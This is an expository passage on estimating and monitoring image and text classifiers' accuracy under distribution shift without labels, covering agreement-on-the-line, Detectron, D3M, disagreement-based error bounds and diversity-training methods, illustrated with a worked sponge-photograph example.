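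Baek and colleagues examined eight shifts in detail. On six of them, the lines for accuracy and agreement each explained at least 97% of the variation. These six included re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, added fog and snow, and satellite images from later years. The two lines had similar slopes, except on one re-collected version of CIFAR-10, where the slopes were 0.77 and 0.84. The relation failed on the other two shifts. On Camelyon17, the tumour slides from a new hospital, the lines explained 26% and 23% of the variation. On iWildCam, which consists of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations, they explained 74% and 42%.

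The table gives the average error of three estimates, in percentage points.

| Deployment data | ALine-D | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, re-collected | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method's main advantage is that a team can check without labels whether to trust the estimate. If the agreement rates don't lie close to a straight line, the team knows not to trust it, and this check was correct on these eight shifts. Thresholded confidence has no comparable test. The method also doesn't require training several networks, because the team can use copies of one network saved at different stages of a single training run. With such copies, the errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1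 and 3.6 on re-collected ImageNet.

There is no proof that the agreement line and the accuracy line must match. Baek and colleagues found that the lines had different slopes and intercepts for nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older kinds of model.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which was trained on a very large and varied dataset, and fine-tune it briefly for their own task. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model begin with almost the same weights, so they may agree too much. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making them differ: starting the final layer from random weights, shuffling the order of the training examples, and training each copy on a different tenth of the data.

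The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the copies had different random final layers. Copies trained on shuffled data or different subsets agreed almost as often on new data as on old, even though their accuracy fell. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with different subsets. For language models that answered questions about Reddit posts, the corresponding errors in the F1 score were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%.

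On language tasks, the method also worked for collections that mixed different foundation models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which are now old. It did not work for foundation models used without fine-tuning, which is how many people use current ones.

These experiments show that a linear agreement trend is not enough to make the accuracy estimate reliable. Shuffled copies of CLIP produced a strong linear trend, which would pass the label-free check, but its slope was wrong. The copies agreed too much because they had inherited the same tendencies. Models that rely on the same wrong feature also agree too much.

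### Networks that all rely on rock

Suppose the sponge team trains several networks and all of them rely on rock. This is likely, because every network trains on the same photographs, and changing the random seed doesn't make rock harder to learn.

Two of these networks each misjudge the ground in 10% of photographs, independently of each other. They agree when both judge it correctly or both misjudge it, so their agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This rate doesn't depend on the outline, so the networks also agree on 82% of the photographs at the new site, even though 40% are mixed cases.

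To fit a line, the team needs networks of different quality. The table covers the seabed where the outline marks the sponge. The networks in it differ in how often they misjudge the ground there, and each is paired with another of the same kind.

| Ground misjudged | Agreement, old site | Agreement, new site | Accuracy, old site | Estimate, new site | True accuracy, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
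| 10% | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 30% | 58% | 58% | 70% | 70% | 54% |

The agreement rates lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, so they pass the label-free check perfectly, yet the accuracy estimate for the deployed network is 32 points too high. ALine-D gives the same estimate because no pair departs from the line. The check misses the error because it tests only whether agreement follows a straight line and can't test whether accuracy follows the same one.

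If one network instead relied on the outline, and misjudged it in 10% of photographs, it would agree with a rock-based network on 82% of the old photographs but only 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 56% of the new ones. A drop that large is a strong reason to look at the photographs on which the two networks disagree, and it is why some methods deliberately train models to disagree. The team still could not tell from the drop which network to believe, because agreement falls by just as much on the seabed where rock marks the sponge.

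### Tests with known wrong features

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested the method on data where they knew the cue. They trained 500 networks on each of six datasets. A majority group made up 90% of the training examples and a minority group 10%, while the test data had equal numbers of each. In three of the datasets, a spurious correlation defined the groups. For instance, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority group consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In the other three, the minority group was rare but not defined by a spurious correlation.

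Where there was no spurious correlation, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly, as Baek and colleagues had found. Where there was one, accuracy followed a curve instead of a line, even after the probit transform, and agreement lay above that curve, so the method would have systematically overestimated accuracy. Liang and colleagues attribute this to networks making the same errors when they rely on the same cue, as in the sponge calculation.

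They also strengthened the correlation in steps while keeping the number of images and the size of each group fixed, and the curve became more pronounced each time. This is good evidence that the correlation causes the curve. The agreement rates curved too, so a team that plots them might notice that something is wrong. The sponge team would not, because its agreement line is perfectly straight.

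Along part of the curve, networks that do better on the majority group do worse on the minority group. For example, one network might be right on 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and another on 95% and 45%. If the reference data is 90% majority and 10% minority, the second network scores higher on it (90% against 87%), but if the groups are equally common in deployment, it scores lower there (70% against 75%).

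All of this is from 2023 or earlier. The largest later test is by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, who ran ten label-free methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They measured whether each method ranks the models for a dataset in the right order. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score means that the method tends to put the worst models first. These were the scores for agreement-on-the-line on some of the datasets:

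| Dataset | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions such as blur and noise | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.93 |
| CivilComments | Demographic groups mentioned in comments | 0.82 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds shown on land | 0.47 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Patients' race and sex, in chest X-rays | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.64 |

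In Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, an attribute such as background or sex correlates strongly with the label in training, and the test data come entirely from the group that models usually do worst on. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. None of the ten methods scored above 0.7 there.

The score on NICO++ shows that changed backgrounds alone don't cause the failure. Yu and colleagues suggest that the relation between image and label changes little in NICO++. They also divided another dataset into groups without a strong spurious correlation, and agreement then scored between 0.68 and 0.92. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key part in the failures.

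A score can fall below zero when networks that agree more are less accurate. This would happen with the sponge networks if every photograph at the new site were a mixed case, because a network would then be right only when it misjudged the ground. Networks that misjudge it 10% of the time would agree on 82% of photographs and be 10% accurate, while networks that misjudge it 20% of the time would agree on 68% and be 20% accurate.

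The benchmark included only 30 networks for each of Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, and a ranking score doesn't measure how far off an accuracy estimate would be. CivilComments is an exception to the pattern, since a mention of a demographic group may be a wrong feature there too.

### When label noise reverses the relation

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the correlation between a model's accuracy on data like the training data and its accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, on images whose colour correlated with the label. They changed a share of the training labels at random and trained until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks that were more accurate on data like the training data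 were also more accurate on test images where colour was less informative. When more labels were wrong, the networks that were more accurate on data like the training data were less accurate on those test images.

More than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in which the region correlated with the label, gave the same result. The relation was negative only when the labels were noisy and the networks had memorised the noise. Without noise, it was positive despite the spurious correlation. With noise, it was weaker but still positive if training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise.

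To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use image details unrelated to the task. Relying on these details does little harm on data similar to the training data, but a distribution shift can change them. Sanyal and colleagues also found in a simulation that collecting more data raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one, because a larger dataset with the same rate of noise contains more wrong labels to memorise.

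The model with the best reference score would then be one of the worst in deployment, even though accuracy-on-the-line seems to justify choosing it. A team can reduce this risk before deployment by rechecking a sample of its training labels and by stopping training before the network fits every training label.

### Bringing in models that err differently

One remedy for shared errors is to make the comparison models err differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, do this in rounds. They train an ensemble and flag the deployment inputs on which its majority vote differs from the deployed model's answer. They add those inputs to the training data, with the majority vote as a provisional label, and train a new ensemble, which may reveal more disagreements. The estimated accuracy is the share of deployment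 inputs left unflagged at the end.

Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the ensemble is right where the deployed model is right, and that it keeps disagreeing with the deployed model on inputs already flagged. It also assumes that on the deployed model's remaining errors, either the ensemble is right or its members disagree with each other. On iWildCam, the method reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. But the last assumption fails for a sponge on sand if the whole ensemble relies on rock. Every member then predicts "no sponge", as the deployed model does, and the photograph goes unflagged. Chen and colleagues note that shared mistakes lead the method to overestimate accuracy.

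A more recent idea is to bring in a model with a different education. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compare the deployed model with a foundation model such as CLIP. Their method, FRAP, has three steps:

1. Rescale the foundation model's scores so that its probabilities on the deployment data come as close as possible to the deployed model's. Without this, CLIP gives every category nearly the same probability.
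2. For each input, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the deployed model's probability for each category by the averaged one and add up the results. Set a threshold on this score in the same way as for thresholded confidence, and count the deployment inputs below it as errors.

For a photograph of a sponge on sand, the deployed model might give "no sponge" a probability of 0.95 while the foundation model gives "sponge" 0.80. The weights are 0.95/1.75 = 0.54 and 0.80/1.75 = 0.46, so the averaged probability of "no sponge" is 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.61. The score is 0.95 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.60. If the foundation model had given "no sponge" 0.80 instead, the score would have been 0.84. With a threshold of 0.7, the method counts the photograph as an error only when the foundation model disagrees with the deployed model.

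FRAP with CLIP misestimated accuracy by an average of 6.53 points across 18 test sets. The next best method, which pairs the model's outputs with labels in the training proportions, was off by 6.72 points, and thresholded confidence was off by about 8.5. The worst of the nine older methods, which takes disagreement between two training runs as the error, was off by 14.87. FRAP was the most accurate method on 6 of the 18 sets, but its error varied a lot. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, it was off by 2 points, compared with 12 for thresholded confidence. On handwritten digits, it was off by 12 points, compared with 2 for average confidence.

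When Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, so much of FRAP's performance comes from the deployed model's own confidence and the threshold. Rescaling does not clearly improve the estimates. With SigLIP, another image and text model, the error was 7.32 points with rescaling and 5.65 with a fixed setting. None of the test sets isolates a known wrong feature, so these results don't show whether FRAP would detect reliance on one.

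That depends on whether the foundation model shares the cue. If it was trained on pictures from the internet, most of the sponges in them may well have been on reefs. More capable models don't necessarily make more independent errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models share more of their errors. If the foundation model also relies on the rock, FRAP estimates the sponge classifier's accuracy at about 90%. If it relies on the outline, and does so accurately and confidently, it disagrees with the classifier on 10% of the old photographs and 42% of the new ones, and FRAP's estimate is 58%.

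That estimate is right only if the outline identifies the sponge, so the team needs a reason to trust the foundation model's choice of cue. The team could test the model on mixed cases from shallow water, where a diver can label them. The results may not hold at other depths, though, because encrusting sponges may be more common at one depth than at another.

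## Detecting harmful shift by searching for models that disagree

Comparing existing networks reveals reliance on a wrong feature only if one of them happens to rely on something else. A team can instead search for a second model, here called a rival, that is about as accurate as the deployed model on the old data but disagrees with it as often as possible on the new data. Some disagreement is always possible, so the team runs the same search on held-out old inputs for comparison. If disagreement is much easier to find on the new inputs, the old labels are no longer enough to determine the right answers there, and the team has reason to raise an alarm. Unlike agreement-on-the-line, this method doesn't require converting disagreement into an accuracy estimate.

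In the sponge example, the deployed network relies on rock, and a suitable rival would rely on the outline. If each misjudges its cue in 10% of photographs, independently of the other, they disagree on 18% of the old photographs. They disagree on 43.6% of the new photographs (0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.82), because 40% of the new photographs are mixed cases.

A small sample is often enough to detect that difference. If the team compares the two networks on ten photographs and raises an alarm at four or more disagreements, it gets a false alarm 9% of the time and detects the new site 70% of the time. With 50 photographs and a threshold of 14, those rates are about 5% and 99%.

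But the team has to find the outline-based network first. If the search produces only other networks that rely on rock, the disagreement rate stays at 18%, and the team gets no alarm even if accuracy has fallen to 58%.

### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It has four steps:

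1. Train a rival on the labelled training data and the new unlabelled batch together. The training rewards right answers on the old data and contradictions of the deployed model on the new batch. With n new inputs, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so contradicting all n counts for less than one more right answer on the old data.
2. Set aside the inputs that this rival contradicts and train another on the rest, up to a maximum of five. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one rival contradicts.
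3. Repeat the whole search 100 times on batches of old inputs that the deployed model has not seen.
4. Raise an alarm if the rate on the new batch is higher than 95% of the rates on the old batches.

The comparison in the last two steps matters because a large network can memorise contradictory answers for a few dozen inputs. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the rivals for too long, the rivals disagreed with the deployed model on nearly every input, old or new. The gap in disagreement between new and old inputs was largest after about 50 small training steps and then shrank. Detectron also stops training a rival if its performance on held-back old data drops more than 5% below the deployed model's.

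A variant of Detectron averages the probabilities from the deployed model and its rivals, then tests whether the averages are spread more evenly across the categories on new inputs than on old ones. Entropy measures this spread, so the test can also detect inputs on which a rival has become less confident without changing its answer.

### From disagreement to a limit on the error

The same search can also give an upper limit on the deployed model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the difference between two disagreement rates. For models h and h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

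Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on deployment data − disagreement on reference data.

If h′ is the true labelling rule, written y*, disagreeing with it is the same as being wrong. So for the deployed model h,

deployment error = reference error + Δ(h, y*).

Nobody knows y*, so they replace it with the rival that makes the discrepancy as large as they can. Their assumption is that the true rule is no worse for the deployed model than this rival, Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

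deployment error ≤ reference error + measured Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of reference and deployment inputs. The last term allows for chance in the samples. At δ = 1% it adds 10.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs of each kind and 3.4 points with 10,000.

The table applies the formula to the sponge classifier, without the allowance for chance. If the outline marks the sponge, the true accuracy is 58%.

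| Rival that the search finds | Disagreement, old sites | Disagreement, new site | Accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on rock, wrong on 10% | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| Relies on the outline, wrong on 10% | 18% | 43.6% | 64.4% |
| Contradicts the deployed network on mixed cases only | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Only the limit of 50% is valid. The outline-based rival uses the right cue, but its mistakes add disagreement at the old sites and remove some on the mixed cases, so its limit is 6.4 points too high. The search is meant to find the rival that copies the deployed network everywhere except on mixed cases. Its limit of 50% holds on both seabeds, and for any other pattern of labels on the mixed cases, because the network's accuracy can't fall below 54%. But on the seabed where rock marks the sponge, this limit is 40 points below the true accuracy.

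Rosenfeld and Garg search only among simple rival models, which apply a new final layer to the deployed network's existing features or to its output scores. They justify this with earlier findings that such features often contain enough information to do well on shifted data. For most training methods, the limit based on output scores was valid in 98.9% of cases across 11 image benchmarks. It differed from the true accuracy by 15 points on average. The average thresholded confidence method differed by only 6.7 points, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases.

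The exception was domain-adversarial training, which deliberately removes whatever distinguishes old inputs from new ones in a network's features. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that their assumption would be less likely to hold there, and the limit was valid in only 75% of those cases. A network that ignores the outline could cause the same problem by accident. If its features are the same for a sponge on sand as for bare sand, no new final layer can separate the two, so the search can't find the rival it needs.

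### Making the search more accurate

Part of the pessimism comes from inputs that are common in both datasets. The search looks for a rival that agrees with the deployed model on old photographs of sponges on rock and contradicts it on new photographs that look the same. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and gives less weight to contradictions on inputs that could be either. In the paper's tests, this reduced the average distance from the true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the limit was valid in 93.4% of cases, down from 98.9%. The method assumes that the model makes no more errors on familiar-looking inputs than before. It measures familiarity using the deployed network's features or outputs, so if the network ignores the outline, sponges on sand could count as familiar.

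Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two categories, the search can also miss disagreement that exists. A count of contradictions is hard to maximise directly, so both Detectron and Rosenfeld and Garg's method use a smoother substitute. Detectron's substitute rewards spreading the rival's probability evenly over every answer except the deployed model's. Suppose there are five categories, and contradiction on some input counts twice as much as agreement. The rival then scores best by giving the deployed model's answer a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four 1/6. The deployed model's answer is still the rival's most probable one, so the two models agree on that input.

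Marchant and colleagues instead penalise only the probability of the deployed model's answer, so the rival can put the rest on a single alternative. This found at least as much disagreement as Rosenfeld and Garg's version in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. In a Detectron test on heart disease with five grades of severity and ten patients per batch, shifted batches scored higher than unshifted ones 91% of the time, compared with 82% before the change. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two possible answers, such as "sponge" and "no sponge".

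### D3M

Detectron needs the training data and trains new networks for every batch, which may be impractical for a hospital computer. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* replaces the search with random sampling. Its method, D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), works in three steps:

1. Train. A network computes features from each input, and its last layer converts them into a score for each category. D3M trains the last layer to give a probability distribution over these scores instead of fixed values. The deployed model's answer ȳᵢ for input i comes from averaging over that distribution.
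2. Calibrate. For a batch of m held-back reference inputs, draw K alternative sets of answers and find the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer to input i in set k, the maximum disagreement rate is

   φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ},

   where 1{…} is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Repeating this on T random batches gives a collection of rates, Φ.
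3. Deploy. Compute the same rate φ̃ for m new inputs and raise an alarm if

   φ̃ ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of Φ,

   where α is the false alarm rate that the team accepts.

The experiments used K = 5,000 and T = 1,000. With α = 10%, D3M raises an alarm when the new batch's rate would rank among roughly the 100 highest of the 1,000 reference rates. After deployment, D3M needs no training data or further training. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, its calibration used less than a tenth as much computation as Detectron's. D3M doesn't yet work for language models that classify inputs by following a prompt, because it needs its own kind of last layer.

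Sampling is a weak substitute for searching. The sampled last layers hardly differed, and even the maximum disagreement rate was about 5% on both old and new data. D3M therefore draws each answer at random, according to its probability, instead of taking the most probable one. This raised the rates to 30–50% on reference data, and they were often 5 to 10 percentage points higher on data where the model had become less accurate.

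The sets of answers that disagree most are then no longer as accurate as the deployed model. On the heart disease data, they were right on 65% of the training examples, while the deployed model was right on 76% of held-back ones. The paper argues that this distortion affects old and new data equally. That is a reasonable defence of the false alarm rate, but the random draws also change what D3M measures. If the sampled layers are nearly identical, a drawn answer differs from the model's own with a probability of roughly one minus the model's confidence. D3M may therefore be largely another measure of confidence, and the rock-based network is nearly as confident at the new site as it was before.

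### Tests with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

The main tests use three shifts known to lower accuracy. For heart disease, the model was trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The other two are CIFAR-10.1, which has re-collected photographs, and Camelyon17, which has slides from a new hospital. D3M's models lost 11 points of accuracy on heart disease, 13 on CIFAR-10.1 and 5 on Camelyon17.

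The table gives the percentage of harmful batches that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs. It also includes two ordinary shift detectors for comparison. One compares the distributions of the model's outputs, and the other trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
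| Telling old from new | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45 / 88 / 100 | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 |
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

Both disagreement methods did far better than the ordinary detectors on CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs look much like the old ones. Detectron generally did better than D3M, even though D3M had the advantage of a 10% allowed false alarm rate. The results for the other methods come from Ginsberg and colleagues, who allowed 5%. The D3M paper's comparison also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which did best on the heart disease data.

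D3M's results varied a lot between training runs. On the heart disease dataset, with batches of 50 patients, the detection rate averaged 69% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a run one standard deviation below the average would catch only 36% of harmful batches. With 20 patients, the average was 25% and the standard deviation 28 points. A team that trains one monitor can't tell whether it works well without batches it knows are harmful. The researchers had such batches, and chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected these same shifts. With 200 inputs per batch, the problem largely disappeared, and D3M detected at least 99% of harmful batches on all three datasets.

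None of these tests isolates a known wrong feature, although Camelyon17 may involve one.

### Hospital records with harmless and harmful shifts

A monitor should also not raise an alarm when a change is harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* tests this on GEMINI, a collection of hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model was trained on patients admitted before 2018, then used on patients from each later half-year, including the first years of COVID-19. Patients and treatments changed, but the model's performance barely did. D3M kept a low alarm rate, while detectors that measure only the distance between old and new inputs raised many alarms.

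The researchers also created a harmful shift by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and testing it on batches of 200 that included growing shares of patients over 85. Performance fell as the share grew, and D3M raised alarms more often. The other detectors caught this shift too, so D3M's advantage on these records was ignoring the harmless changes.

This result supports using disagreement to separate harmful from harmless shifts, but it comes from one model and one set of changes. The patients over 85 were also an easy case, because their age alone distinguishes them from everyone in the training data.

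### What a 10% false alarm rate costs

A false alarm rate of 10% means that one unshifted batch in ten raises an alarm. A team that checks a batch every week can expect 5.2 false alarms a year (52 × 0.1) and has about a 75% chance of at least one in any three months.

How much the team can trust an alarm also depends on how often accuracy falls. Suppose accuracy is down in four weeks of the year and the monitor catches 70% of those weeks. With a 10% false alarm rate in the other 48 weeks, the team gets an average of 2.8 correct alarms and 4.8 false ones a year, so nearly two in three alarms are false.

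Lowering the rate to 5% would halve the false alarms but also catch fewer real failures. Testing monthly batches instead would reduce false alarms to 1.2 a year and provide about four times as many inputs per test, but a failure could go unnoticed for a month. Requiring alarms in two consecutive weeks would leave about one false alarm every two years if the weeks are independent. But a weekly monitor with a 70% detection rate would then have only a 49% chance of reporting a failure within its first two weeks.

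The 10% false alarm rate applies only to data that resemble the reference data. If the camera or the water changes in some harmless way, the rate could be higher, and the team can't measure it without labels.

### When the logic fails

An alarm means that another model fits the old labels but disagrees with the deployed one, and that other model may be the wrong one. The two sponge networks disagree equally often on either seabed, so any detector that responds to their disagreement raises a correct alarm on one seabed and a false alarm on the other.

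D3M's mathematical guarantees do not remove this problem. They apply to an ideal version that finds exactly the rival that disagrees most, and they define a deteriorating shift as one where some equally good rival disagrees with the deployed model more on new data than on old. Both seabeds meet that definition. The paper gives a condition under which the definition matches a real fall in accuracy. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's reference error and κ is the largest difference between how often any kind of input occurs in the old data and in the new. In the sponge example, ε is 0.1 and κ is at least 0.4, because mixed cases go from 0% to 40%, so disagreement would have to rise by at least 100 percentage points, but it rises by 25.6.

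The opposite failure is raising no alarm when accuracy has fallen. Whether this happens depends on which alternative models the search can reach. D3M varies only the last layer, so all its alternatives use the features that the deployed network learned. If those features leave out the outline, more sampling can't add it. Detectron can do better because it adjusts the network itself, so an alternative model could learn the outline. That model could then disagree with the deployed network on 40% of the new photographs without losing any accuracy on the old ones.

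But a sufficiently flexible rival can change its answer based on any difference between old and new photographs, including greener water. The D3M paper notes that a very flexible family of models makes most shifts look harmful, while a simple family may contain no rival that disagrees. The team therefore has to decide which rivals are plausible, and this rules out some labelling rules, just as the assumptions behind accuracy estimates do.

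An inaccurate deployed model also makes harmful shift harder to detect. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of the old inputs can disagree on 60% of them, which leaves little room for disagreement to increase on new data. If the maximum disagreement rate is no higher on new data than on old, even the ideal version of D3M detects a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises a false alarm.

All three methods also assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, so they would miss a change in which transactions are fraudulent if the transactions themselves looked the same as before.

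### From an alarm to a cue

An alarm does not identify the feature at fault, because a rival that relies on the outline could produce the same disagreement rate as one that relies on the colour of the water. The inputs that rivals contradict are more informative. On CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues found that the deployed model was more accurate on the inputs that remained after they removed the contradicted ones, so its errors were concentrated among the inputs they removed.

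The sponge team could therefore show a biologist the photographs on which the networks disagree and ask what they have in common. Many might show sponge-like shapes on sand. But if the rival network has memorised where to disagree, the photographs may have nothing in common. The biologist may also see a pattern that neither network used. To connect the disagreement to a particular cue, the team needs rivals trained to rely on different features.

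## Finding the cue by training models that use different features

Labelled data often don't determine which features a network has to use, so networks that use different features can fit the data about equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. These models can behave very differently in deployment.

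### Equally good models that behave differently

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case numbers determine only that difference. β = 0.5 per day with D = 4 days and β = 0.35 per day with D = 10 days both give growth of 0.25 per day. But at the peak, 15% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and 36% in the second.

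Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on ordinary tests, but some associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others.

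Chance can therefore partly determine which wrong feature a model learns. But retraining with new seeds rarely produces what the sponge team needs, a model that uses a different cue, because networks tend to learn the easiest one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds, after removing every training image in which the background didn't match the bird. Two ordinary networks combined classified only 34.8% of images correctly in the group they did worst on.

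A few labelled mixed cases in the training data would make the problem easier. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds them by slightly disturbing the inputs to a fully trained network. The network's answers change far more often on images that go against the cue, because it has fitted those images individually. Giving these images more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs from 57.3% to 80.8%. The sponge team has no labelled mixed cases, so it has to use the unlabelled photographs from the new site.

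### Three ways to train for disagreement

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a single network with two or more heads. Each head is a final layer that turns the network's shared features into an answer. If fᵢ is head i and ŷᵢ is its answer, training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

L is the usual penalty for errors on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer helps predict the other. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent. The last term measures how far each head's mix of answers is from the expected proportions p(y), and it stops a head from giving every new photograph the same answer. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

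DivDis trains its heads to be independent of each other rather than to disagree completely, because a head that reverses every answer of another head still uses the same feature.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does push for complete disagreement. It trains one network h₁ in the ordinary way, then trains a second, h₂, to minimise

error penalty on labelled data + α Σ −log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)].

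The sum runs over the unlabelled inputs, p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to answer 0, and α sets the weight of disagreement. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the two networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

ACE, developed by the company Aligned AI and university researchers, asks for disagreement on only some of the inputs. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, have the user set a lower bound on the share of mixed cases. With 1,000 photographs and a bound of 10%, ACE selects the 50 that are most likely to get 0 from the first head and 1 from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. To the error penalty on labelled data it then adds

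(1/k) Σ_{x in T₀₁} [ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ_{x in T₁₀} [ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0)],

where T₀₁ and T₁₀ are the two selected groups, k is the size of each, and ℓ₁(0) is minus the logarithm of the probability that head 1 gives to answer 0. The heads become more confident in the disagreements they already lean towards. ACE repeats the selection throughout training and raises the bound gradually from zero.

The next table shows the three penalties for the sponge site, where 40% of photographs are mixed cases. The first model relies on rock. Both models answer "sponge" half the time, always with 95% confidence, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one answering "sponge". Lower values are better within a column, but values are not comparable across columns.

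| Second model | Disagreement at the new site | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on rock | 0% | 0.38 | 2.35 | 6.09 |
| Relies on the outline | 40% | 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.21 |
| Contradicts the first on half the photographs | 50% | 0 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| Reverses every answer | 100% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

As long as new photographs of sponges on rock look like the old ones, all three methods favour a second model that uses the outline over another that uses the rock. Disagreement beyond that improves DivDis's objective very little and ACE's not at all. D-BAT's objective keeps rewarding more disagreement, so only the labelled data limit it. If the water at the new site is greener, the second model can use the colour to determine which photographs to disagree on, as Detectron's rivals can. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling old inputs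 from new ones is easier than learning another feature, and Daniels and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ACE. Correcting the colours in both sets of photographs before training would remove this particular difference.

### What the disagreements reveal

If training works, the team gets a rock-based model and an outline-based one, and can sort the new photographs by how far apart the two models' answers are. Suppose each model misjudges its cue 10% of the time, as before. The models then disagree on 43.6% of the photographs, and three-quarters of those are mixed cases (0.4 × 0.82 / 0.436). A biologist who looks through the disagreements can see that one model follows the rock and the other the outline, even if she can't tell which photographs show sponges. The team can then test this suspicion by editing photographs.

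A similar comparison could help in medicine. Lee and colleagues mention X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the drain doctors use to treat them. A classifier that detects the drain will miss untreated patients. If a second model relied on the lung itself, the two models would disagree on those patients, and a radiologist could see that the drain was missing.

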